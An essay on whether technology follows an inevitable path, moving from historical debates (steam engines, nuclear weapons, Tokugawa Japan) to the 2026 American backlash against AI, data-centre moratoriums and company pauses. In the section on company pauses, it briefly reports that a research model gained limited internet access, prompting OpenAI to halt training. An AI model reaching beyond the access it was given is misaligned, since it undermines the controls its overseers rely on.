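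Heilbroner argued that technologies arrive in a fixed order because each machine depends on earlier advances. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could make a useful one until founders could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Heilbroner added three pieces of evidence: inventors often come up with the same thing at about the same time, technology makes no sudden leaps, and scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He did not regard this as proof. The point about prediction is the weakest, since he himself cited a catalogue of failed forecasts.

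A steam-mill depends on earlier inventions, so nobody could have had one in 1500, but that doesn't explain why people had built them by 1800. Heilbroner accepted that society influences whether a technology is taken up. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries because governments and buyers took little interest. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner concluded that determinism best describes one period, in which market economies produce new technology quickly and the institutions for guiding it are still weak. If he was right, stronger institutions would make technological change less deterministic.

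The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was more pessimistic. In *The Technological Society*, he compared technical progress to counting, because someone can always add one more. He thought it stopped or reversed only when a whole society collapsed. But he was describing technology as a whole, and accepted that a particular technique can meet a barrier. A country can therefore drop a technique without contradicting him. For half a century after the last Apollo flight, nobody could land people on the Moon, while computers and medicines kept improving. Ellul also traced the modern growth of technology to five conditions that had never coincided before the eighteenth century, including a growing population and a society loose enough to accept change. Even in his determinist account, then, that growth might never have begun.

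The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of the claim that technological trajectories are inevitable. His "technological completion conjecture", proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that as long as research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because someone may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

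Bostrom says the conjecture could be false, because some capability may be too difficult ever to reach or because nobody happens to develop it. But it sets no dates, so even a three-century ban would not count against it. It also concerns capabilities, such as being able to fly, rather than particular machines, and Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it. He also accepts that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only slow, occasional invention.

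### What simultaneous invention shows

Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922 and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions exist. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260. He thought that discoveries were normally made by several people independently.

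Such lists cannot show how common the pattern is because, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, their compilers looked for examples and did not survey all ideas. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025), as quoted by (Roughly) Daily, gives Clancy's tentative estimates that about 2–3% of scientific discoveries are made simultaneously and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next decade. These rates probably understate how replaceable inventors are, because others who were close to a result usually stop once someone publishes it, and nobody learns whether they would have succeeded.

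The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) draws a stronger conclusion. He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed the 1922 list and found the inventors interchangeable, as one would expect if the inventions were bound to happen. But interchangeable people can also all miss the same thing, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 with an analogy. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, about 368 apples will have no hand on them, 184 will have two and 61 will have three. Merton's list looked much the same for multiple discoveries, with 179 made by two people and 51 made by three.

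So a world in which simultaneous discovery is common could still miss more than a third of what it might have found. That share shrinks as people keep trying. If a second thousand men reach for the same apples, about 14% remain untouched, and after a third thousand about 5% do. This fits Bostrom's conjecture well, because effort that never stops eventually finds nearly everything, though chance can determine when a discovery is made. Real inventors, however, do not work blindfolded, and they look hardest where they expect money or fame.

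Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that only rerunning history could prove his case for inevitability. Nobody can list the inventions that were possible but never made.

Heilbroner also quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different ways to fly and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner took such clusters as evidence that inventions have common causes, but they are equally good evidence that no single design had to win. With 21 ways to fly, people were very likely to find one, but the cluster gives no reason to think it had to be the fixed-wing aeroplane.

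### How society shapes technology

Most scholars who study technology think social groups shape it. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, an essay in the magazine Technology and Society (2026), contrasts this view with the language of politicians and computer scientists, who speak of AI as an outside force that people must adapt to.

The standard example of social shaping is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in 1984. In the 1870s and 1880s young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women and older men found it dangerous, and makers designed lower ones for them. The air-filled tyre was invented to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and adopted the tyre only after it won races. Different groups of riders therefore disagreed about what made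 a good bicycle. But by 1900 people in many countries were riding much the same low-wheeled machine, so a determinist can reply that the disagreement only delayed the best design.

The technology that becomes dominant is sometimes not clearly the best. Economists speak of path dependence when an early advantage, even an accidental one, affects which technology people use later, and they call the extreme form lock-in. Most nuclear reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel, largely because the American navy chose that design for submarines in the early 1950s. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that by the time engineers had developed rivals such as gas-cooled reactors, manufacturers had so much experience with ordinary water that the others could not catch up. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969, but Canada kept a different one that uses heavy water, so the lock-in was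 not complete.

Lock-in can also delay a technology for decades. The Verfassungsblog essay suggests that research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have fallen behind because early funding and computers favoured programs that followed explicit rules. Elsewhere Maas concedes that this "was not a permanent lockin really". The electric car also came back, after a century in which petrol cars added a great deal of carbon dioxide to the air.

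Jedlička cites the military historian Alex Roland, who argues that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. On this view, people choose both when they invent something and when they use it. The image is less helpful when a neighbouring society has already used a technology to get better weapons, because the technology is then harder to refuse.

### Competition as the driving force

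If people choose freely, it is puzzling that so many societies end up with the same technologies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He calls it military–economic adaptationism, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies adopt or refuse technologies for all sorts of reasons, including religion, habit and the interests of powerful people.
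2. Some of the technologies make the societies that adopt them richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies that refused fall behind. Rivals conquer some of them or take over their markets, and others copy the technology to avoid this.
4. Eventually nearly all the surviving societies use it.

People can refuse a technology at every stage, but those who refuse either lose their independence or change their minds. Someone looking back over several centuries sees only the result, so technology seems to have followed a path of its own.

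The speed of the process depends on how much growth a country loses by refusing a technology. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one refuses a technology and grows a percentage point a year more slowly as a result. The other's economy will be about 28% larger after 25 years and twice as large after 70. If the refusal slows growth by a tenth of a point, the gap after 70 years is only 7%, which better government or luck could easily make up.

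The pressure to adopt a technology is therefore strong only when rivals can reach the society that refuses it, the advantage is large and comes fairly soon, and no substitute offers most of that advantage. The society must also lack a strong protector, and its rivals must be unable to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. The Amish can refuse the car and keep growing in number because the American state defends them and their neighbours will drive them.

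Dafoe himself gives most weight to the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one town for ten years will mostly see people making choices, while one who compares continents over five centuries will mostly see convergence, and both can be right.

### Three tests: Japan, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Tokugawa Japan fits the mechanism well. Isolation let the country keep the matchlock safely for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the chief town of the Satsuma domain, and the next year ships from four Western countries attacked the Chōshū domain's forts at Shimonoseki. Both domains responded by buying Western weapons, and within five years they had overthrown the shogunate. The new government introduced railways and conscription, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Competition had removed the old rulers and led the country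 to adopt Western technology, but this took more than 200 years, so several generations of Japanese lived with the consequences of the shoguns' choice rather than those of European technology.

Nuclear power is a weak test of the mechanism because a country can refuse it without losing much competitiveness. Germany's phase-out cost roughly 0.1–0.3% of the country's output a year, which is too little for a rival to exploit, and most of that was the value placed on lives lost rather than lost production. Countries without reactors can also burn gas or import electricity. But Italy and Belgium reversed their bans after energy prices rose, so economic pressure may work slowly through voters even when the cost is small.

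Nuclear weapons are a much harder test, because they are far more powerful than any other weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Verfassungsblog essay estimates that governments started or considered about 31 to 38 weapons programmes, and most of those governments gave up. Ten states have built a weapon, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it, and South Africa, which built six and then dismantled them. So about 70% of the states that started or considered a programme never built a weapon.

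This share overstates the restraint, since some governments only considered a bomb and probably had little prospect of making one. But Sweden ended a serious programme, partly because it doubted that a few bombs would make it safer.

Many of the refusals happened under conditions that weaken competition. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Force ended Iraq's programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Many people see the invasions as a result of giving up the warheads, although Ukraine had never been able to launch the missiles on its own.

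The atomic bomb was also invented partly because of a race that was not really taking place. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The letter helped start the American programme, but according to the essay in Technology and Society, Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Dafoe's mechanism can therefore operate through fear of a rival that is doing very little. Better information about Germany might have delayed the bomb by years, but somebody would very probably have built one by now.

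### Cardwell's law

A society can also lose its technological lead without rejecting any particular technology. The British historian Donald Cardwell observed in 1972 that no nation has been very creative in technology for more than a short period. Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. Northern Italian cities led Europe in the late Middle Ages, the Dutch in the seventeenth century and the British from about 1750. By 1900 American and German firms were ahead in electricity and chemicals.

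Mokyr argues that technological success creates groups with skills and equipment to protect, and that these groups eventually become strong enough to slow further change. Europe kept inventing because it had many competing states, so when one slowed down, another took over.

The "law" is only a loose generalisation, because nobody has defined how long a short period is, and the United States has been at or near the technological frontier for more than a century. Still, it explains how real refusals can occur in many countries while almost none last worldwide. It also suggests a limit to determinism, because the process depends on another country being ready to take over, and a worldwide agreement or a single world government might leave no such country.

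### Two counts of refusals

Kelly and Maas have both tried to count refusals of technology, and they reached opposite conclusions. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly looked for every large prohibition of the past 1,000 years, counting official orders against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group. He found about 40, which he thinks is very few. He calls them postponements and says they lasted little longer than a technology normally takes to become obsolete. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases and argues that the true number is probably higher, because people forget technologies that nobody built.

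Kelly's method favours his conclusion. He counted only bans made by official order, which leaves out the weapons programmes that governments quietly cancelled and the research that funders declined to support. His chart of how long bans last includes only bans that had ended, so it leaves out any that held. This also distorts his finding that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. Kelly drew the chart around 2006, so a ban from 1400 could appear in it after lasting 300 years, but a ban from 1990 could appear only if it had lasted about 16 years or less. The chart would slope downwards even if bans were lasting as long as ever. He also counts a ban as futile if the technology survives anywhere else in the world.

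Maas's list has the opposite flaw, because it mixes refusals with delays that nobody decided on, though Maas describes the cases as candidates and says many need much more analysis. The Verfassungsblog essay gives six reasons for delay, and at least four rest on examples that fail the four-part test for a real choice: the flying shuttle, English sawmills, the early electric car and Japanese guns. The abandoned projects are stronger cases, but abandoning some of them sacrificed nothing of value. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it is hard to see what any state would have gained by building it. The Soviet Union's cancelled computer network, OGAS, would have been more useful, but its cancellation did not stop Americans from building the internet.

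Both counts include Japan's supposed ban on guns, which The Technium says lasted a century and Maas says lasted 250 years. The ban never existed, since villagers owned guns throughout the period. Kelly also counts a three-century ban on exploration ships in Ming China, although the court legalised most private overseas trade in 1567.

A better list would not settle the matter, because neither author knows how many technologies governments had good reason to refuse. Refusing forty out of fifty such technologies would be a far better record than refusing 160 out of 100,000.

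### Is the path of AI already fixed?

A bold recent statement of determinism comes from Mechanize, which launched as a startup developing virtual work environments (Zvi, *You Better Mechanize*). *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. It concludes that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

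Some proponents of inevitability point to simultaneous invention and to the similarities between the Spanish and Aztec civilisations, which developed separately for over 10,000 years yet both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and the concept of zero. They also try to explain away cases where societies seem to have refused a technology. In their view, people could restrict nuclear power because it has good substitutes, and have not cloned humans because cloning would take many decades to bring any advantage. They argue that attempts to block a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as with nuclear weapons, the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

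Several of these examples don't show whether a society can refuse a technology. Britain used its machines as much as it could and banned their export to keep them from other countries, so the ban's failure shows that secrets leak. The encryption rules were mostly a government's attempt to keep a technology for itself. Nobody prevented nuclear weapons, but most of the governments that thought about building them never did.

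In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the essay point by point. He notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts, but Drago rejects it because they could have used handcarts or wheelbarrows. His objection isn't decisive, since Europeans had carts for thousands of years and seem to have taken up the wheelbarrow only in the Middle Ages. But the toys do show that a society can know of a useful device and not use it, which is all Drago needs. Determinists can point out that invaders with horses, steel and guns conquered the Aztecs in 1521.

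Drago's second objection is that Barnett and colleagues weaken their claim. They begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses, but later say only that it cannot refuse those with overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks even this can't be tested, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology people refused cannot have been very important. This is a fair criticism of the essay but not of Dafoe's mechanism, because people can sometimes measure the advantage beforehand, as in 1842, when Japanese scholars could see that their coastal defences were poor.

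Drago also argues that people have repeatedly changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before they could compete with coal, which helped to make them cheap. AI came sooner than it might have because Google published the design behind today's language models and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. Barnett and colleagues partly concede that such decisions can change the timing when they say that people can choose to hasten automation.

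They disagree most about the form AI will take. Barnett and colleagues argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms, so tools that assist workers will lose to machines that replace them. Drago expects strong demand for tools that keep people employable, and thinks the few researchers able to advance AI could choose to build those. On cost alone, Barnett and colleagues probably have the better argument for the long run. By the conditions above, AI should also be much harder to refuse than nuclear power was, because its advantages could be broad and rivals can reach one another easily. But their argument assumes that firms compete under rules that allow full automation, and governments make those rules. (Whether governments could agree to halt AI is a question about the present backlash.)

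Drago suggests that the company calls its goal inevitable partly to recruit, and its essay does end with an invitation to apply for jobs. That motive would not make the argument wrong, but people who believe nothing can stop a technology are less likely to try, which makes it more likely that the technology will go ahead.

### When it arrives and how people use it

All the technologies in the table exist, so determinists can claim each of them. Governments and firms still settled a good deal about them.

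| Technology | What changed the timing | What people decided about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car | Slow spread of electricity to homes, then lock-in | Utilities left rural homes unconnected, and most buyers chose petrol |
| Nuclear weapons | Fear of a German bomb | Most states that considered them did without, and nobody has used one in war since 1945 |
| Nuclear power | The American submarine programme | France relies on it, and Austria never opened its only plant |
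| Supersonic airliner | Government subsidies | The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land |

Rules on how a technology is used can survive competition even when a ban on it could not. Britain kept its cotton mills, but in 1833 Parliament barred children under nine from working in most textile factories and limited the hours of older children. Mill owners warned that foreign competitors would ruin them. Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth for the rest of the century, and other industrial countries passed similar laws.

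A delay can also be valuable in itself. Kelly grants that some people, like the Amish, find postponement useful, and that a better replacement may turn up in the meantime. Saxony's ban on the ribbon loom lasted 45 years, the whole working life of a weaver who was 20 when it began.

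## Is the backlash against AI a turn of the same kind?

Opponents of artificial intelligence are now pressing for bans as well as rules on how people use it. In the United States, where the backlash is easiest to measure, more than 300 local governments have paused the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. A bill in Congress would outlaw the most advanced systems, and two leading companies have briefly paused some of their own work. Little of this is a turn against growth. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but most also think the government should make economic growth a high priority.

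### How widespread the worry is

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 American adults in September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said "too fast". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had given almost the same figure, 63%.

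Americans' worry about AI is not growing quickly overall. In June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that the spread of AI made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, a change within the margin of error. Young adults are an exception, with 47% of those aged 18 to 29 telling Gallup that AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025.

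Meanwhile, more people are using AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, though more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. Europeans behaved similarly when they refused to grow genetically modified crops but kept importing modified soya to feed their animals.

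### Limits on data centres

Local governments have acted much faster than national politicians. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, uses a database kept by a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia. By early November the group had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states. Of the moratoriums it reviewed, local governments passed 196 in June, July and August, more than in the first five months of the year combined, but only 28 in September. The most common length is one year, and local governments have extended at least 25 moratoriums.

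Voters have been even less friendly, approving 33 of the 34 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres and rejecting all 13 that would have encouraged them. (Hunter places all 47 votes on 3 November, midterm election day. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, uses the same source but counts votes from the whole year.) These places had people who cared enough to put the question on the ballot, so the results probably exaggerate the hostility elsewhere. But in a national Gallup survey in March, 71% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own area.

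New York went furthest among the states. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state from issuing certain environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) says the pause will last up to a year. But the order sets no deadline and runs until officials finish a study of the industry's effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education. In early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

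Other states have been more cautious. Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 14 legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York.

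Local moratoriums on data centres have so far delayed very little construction. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports an audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Companies plan about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with a moratorium, but SemiAnalysis expects delays to only three projects, which total about 2.3 gigawatts. Companies are expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service nationwide in 2027. Most of the moratoriums do not apply to a planned project's site or permits, or do not affect its timetable. The audit leaves out a pause in Texas, so the true delay may be larger.

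Many of these pauses also fail the fourth condition for a real choice, because the town gave up nothing. Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" on 10 November, when it had no applications for any. Edmond, Oklahoma, and Oshkosh, Wisconsin, also acted before any project was pending. Two communities in Kansas have voted for lasting bans, which could cost them tax revenue later. New York gave up more, because its pause affects some of the 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting to connect to its grid.

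President Donald Trump wrote in August that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". That is unlikely for a single town, because its residents can use AI from a data centre anywhere. His administration has tried to speed up construction, but data centres rarely need federal permits, so states and localities still decide whether to allow them. Many of the local pauses expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when it will become clearer how many were first steps towards a ban.

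### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The bill would ban it and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

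If Congress passed the bill, it would be a much clearer case of technological restraint than the local pauses, because the United States would be giving up something its companies are trying hard to build. Its prospects look poor while Trump is president. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. (This Sanders is an Associated Press reporter.)

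### Four motives, and how far they resemble degrowth

Local restrictions on data centres come mostly from worry about electricity bills and water. Concern about water and energy use resembles degrowth, whose advocates want to cap the use of resources, but concern about bills does not, because people who want cheaper electricity usually want to go on using it. The nearest precedents are the protests at Bodega Bay and Wyhl, where people living near a planned nuclear plant did not want it there. A town that turns a data centre away also cannot stop the next county from accepting it, so its refusal may not reduce the total amount of computing.

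Fear for jobs is closer to the threshing-machine riots. In May a majority of Americans told CBS News that AI would take away jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He is the kind of opponent Mokyr's account predicts, an older worker who cannot exchange his skill for a new one. But fear for jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because young adults are the most likely to think AI harmful, yet somewhat less likely than older people to expect it to cut jobs. Degrowth's advocates would also protect workers, by sharing out less work, whereas people who fear losing a job to AI more often want to keep the job and the pay.

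Both movements distrust companies. Most Americans tell Gallup they have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Voters in Perry, Ohio, now require data-centre developers to give financial guarantees in exchange for tax breaks, and in Janesville, Wisconsin, any project above $450 million on a former car-factory site needs voters' approval. These voters were bargaining over terms, much as some Panamanians did over their copper mine. Many advocates of degrowth, however, doubt that private companies should make such decisions at all.

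Of the four motives, fear of losing control of AI has the least to do with degrowth. It would remain even if AI used no water and made everyone rich. About 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The closest precedent is the pause on recombinant DNA research, when biologists feared that a laboratory organism might escape. Jones's argument that people who are already rich have more reason to avoid a small chance of catastrophe fits this motive better than the others.

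The public's highest priorities in the AP-NORC poll are keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but nearly all the new restrictions that have passed concern land, water and electricity. Councils control zoning but have no power over what a company trains its models to do.

### The pauses companies have made

Some AI companies have also stopped work voluntarily. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

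Anthropic's pause was a precaution. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model pursues the goals its makers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted it, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

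The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Such a small effect makes sense if Anthropic's smaller experiments keep producing results and other companies do not stop. The estimate comes from a model, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to give governments much extra time. Six weeks may still be long enough for the more modest aim of fixing weaknesses in Anthropic's own security.

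In 1974 biologists everywhere put off the same experiments, so those who waited did not fall far behind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone. OpenAI's pause also resembles a factory halting its line after an accident, which a careful firm would do in any industry. Anthropic gave up time in a race without having had an accident, so its delay fits the four-part test better.

### What a speed limit is for

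The best formal argument for slowing a technology is in *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026). They start from the fact that people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use is risky because it can't be reversed, while waiting is safe but postpones any benefits.

A simplified example shows how much depends on what people learn by waiting. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm a year over the same period. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units on average. If a year's wait reveals whether it is beneficial or harmful, people can adopt it for the remaining nine years only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 units on average.

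| What people assume | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth, and nobody can undo adoption | 20 | 72 |
| Waiting reveals nothing, and nobody can undo adoption | 20 | 18 |
| A year of use or of waiting reveals the truth, and people can undo adoption | 74 | 72 |

Waiting is much better only in the first row, where people can learn something useful and cannot reverse the decision. In the third row, a bad technology does harm for one year before people withdraw it, and that harm is slightly smaller than the loss from a year without a good one.

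A company may see the choice differently from the public. If it received all the benefits in the first row but bore only a tenth of the harm, it would value adopting now at 80 − 6 = 74 and waiting at 72, so it would go ahead even though the public would be far better off if it waited. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company likewise either is hurt less by the harms than society is or gains more than its share from success. It may also know more than the regulator.

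Their solution is to cap how far the company may scale up the technology at each date. Using only what it knows, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself, and forbids the company to go beyond that path. The cap rises when the news is good. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes.

The cap works even when the company knows more than the regulator. A company that is keener on risk than the public would normally push right up to the cap. If it holds back, it has probably learned something bad or wants to keep its options open, and the public gains from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. But the guarantee is relative to what the regulator could achieve on its own information, so it is weak when the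 regulator is badly informed.

They also prove, for a technology with a finite number of possible levels, that the cap is the only such rule that the regulator would still have reason to follow later. Past restrictions have often lacked this property. Sweden's parliament promised in 1980 to end nuclear power by 2010, but by then its successors no longer wanted to. A cap that moves with the evidence does not require a later government to enforce a date it no longer believes in. In practice, though, a later government may have different values as well as new information, while the model has a single regulator whose values never change.

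Waiting can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to make the technology safer, through new laws or safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to allow for this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a related argument about politics. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, because they move so slowly while AI advances quickly.

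Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue that governments should already be capping AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This argument is weak, because a risk can be unwise even if it turns out well. They were also writing in June, before OpenAI's pauses. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

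### Delayed benefits and rivals who do not wait

The simplest objection to holding AI back is that people would lose the good it could do in the meantime. In the example above, they lose 8 units of benefit by waiting a year. AI Impacts' estimate for COVID-19 vaccines is probably too high, but it shows that even a two-month delay can matter a great deal when a technology saves lives. Nobody knows how many people would die because of a similar delay to AI, and the number depends on which uses people delay. Under a cap on training the largest new models, doctors and scientists would keep the tools they already have but wait longer for better ones.

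The second objection is that rivals will not stop. This is Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown, and the Mechanize essay goes further, arguing that nobody can refuse a technology with overwhelming advantages. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not address this objection, because it has one company and one regulator.

Adding a rival to the example shows when the objection is decisive. Suppose the rival may adopt the technology at once and, if it is bad, do the same harm to everyone. If the rival is certain to do so, a country that waits still bears the 60 units of expected harm, so the value of waiting falls from 72 to 12, while adopting now is still worth 20. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance that the rival adopts is below about 87%. If the rival's head start also halved the benefits left for later adopters, the threshold would fall to about 54%.

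The numbers are invented, but the example shows that having a rival does not automatically defeat the case for waiting. Much depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead and how long its advantage would last, and people can be badly wrong about both. America's fear of a German atomic bomb was mostly mistaken, though the present fear of China has better grounds because its AI developers are real competitors. An agreement that both sides could check would make a rival less likely to go ahead, and would strengthen the case for waiting more than any pause by a single company.

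### Does AI have what made past restraint possible?

Maas and AI Impacts list features that helped people hold back technologies in the past. The four that matter most here are visible facilities, strong norms, control by a single institution, and a long development period before anyone makes a profit.

Large AI data centres are clearly visible. Nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, which is why town councils have been able to act at all. Argentina and Brazil could likewise agree to inspect each other's nuclear plants because they knew where the plants were. But inspectors outside a data centre cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is also a file that a thief or a buyer can copy and run somewhere else. Governments could therefore limit the number of large data centres much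 more easily than they could limit what companies do in them.

Norms against building more powerful AI are weak but may be growing stronger. Most people want AI to go more slowly, and the Associated Press reports that even leaders of companies building frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But those leaders have not stopped building the models. Medical researchers who infected volunteers without a review board's approval would risk their careers, whereas an engineer who trains a more powerful model is more likely to be promoted.

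No single institution controls AI. After the recombinant DNA pause, the National Institutes of Health could enforce safety rules through its grants. NASA could end Moon landings by canceling its own, because nobody else was running any. With AI, towns control the land for data centers, states issue most of the permits, and companies decide what to train. Few companies can build the most advanced models so far, which would make it easier for a government to bring them together. But several are outside American jurisdiction, and no international body has authority over all of them.

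AI meets the last condition least well. Geoengineering and human cloning offer no quick profit, so few companies lost anything when scientists held back. AI companies already have paying customers, and each improvement brings in more. Nobody has made money from superintelligence yet, but companies are working towards it by improving products they already sell, so there is no unprofitable stage at which they would be more willing to stop. A law against superintelligence would have to draw a line somewhere in that range of products. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does so with a list of precursor traits, and Reason objects that some of today's AI already crosses that line.
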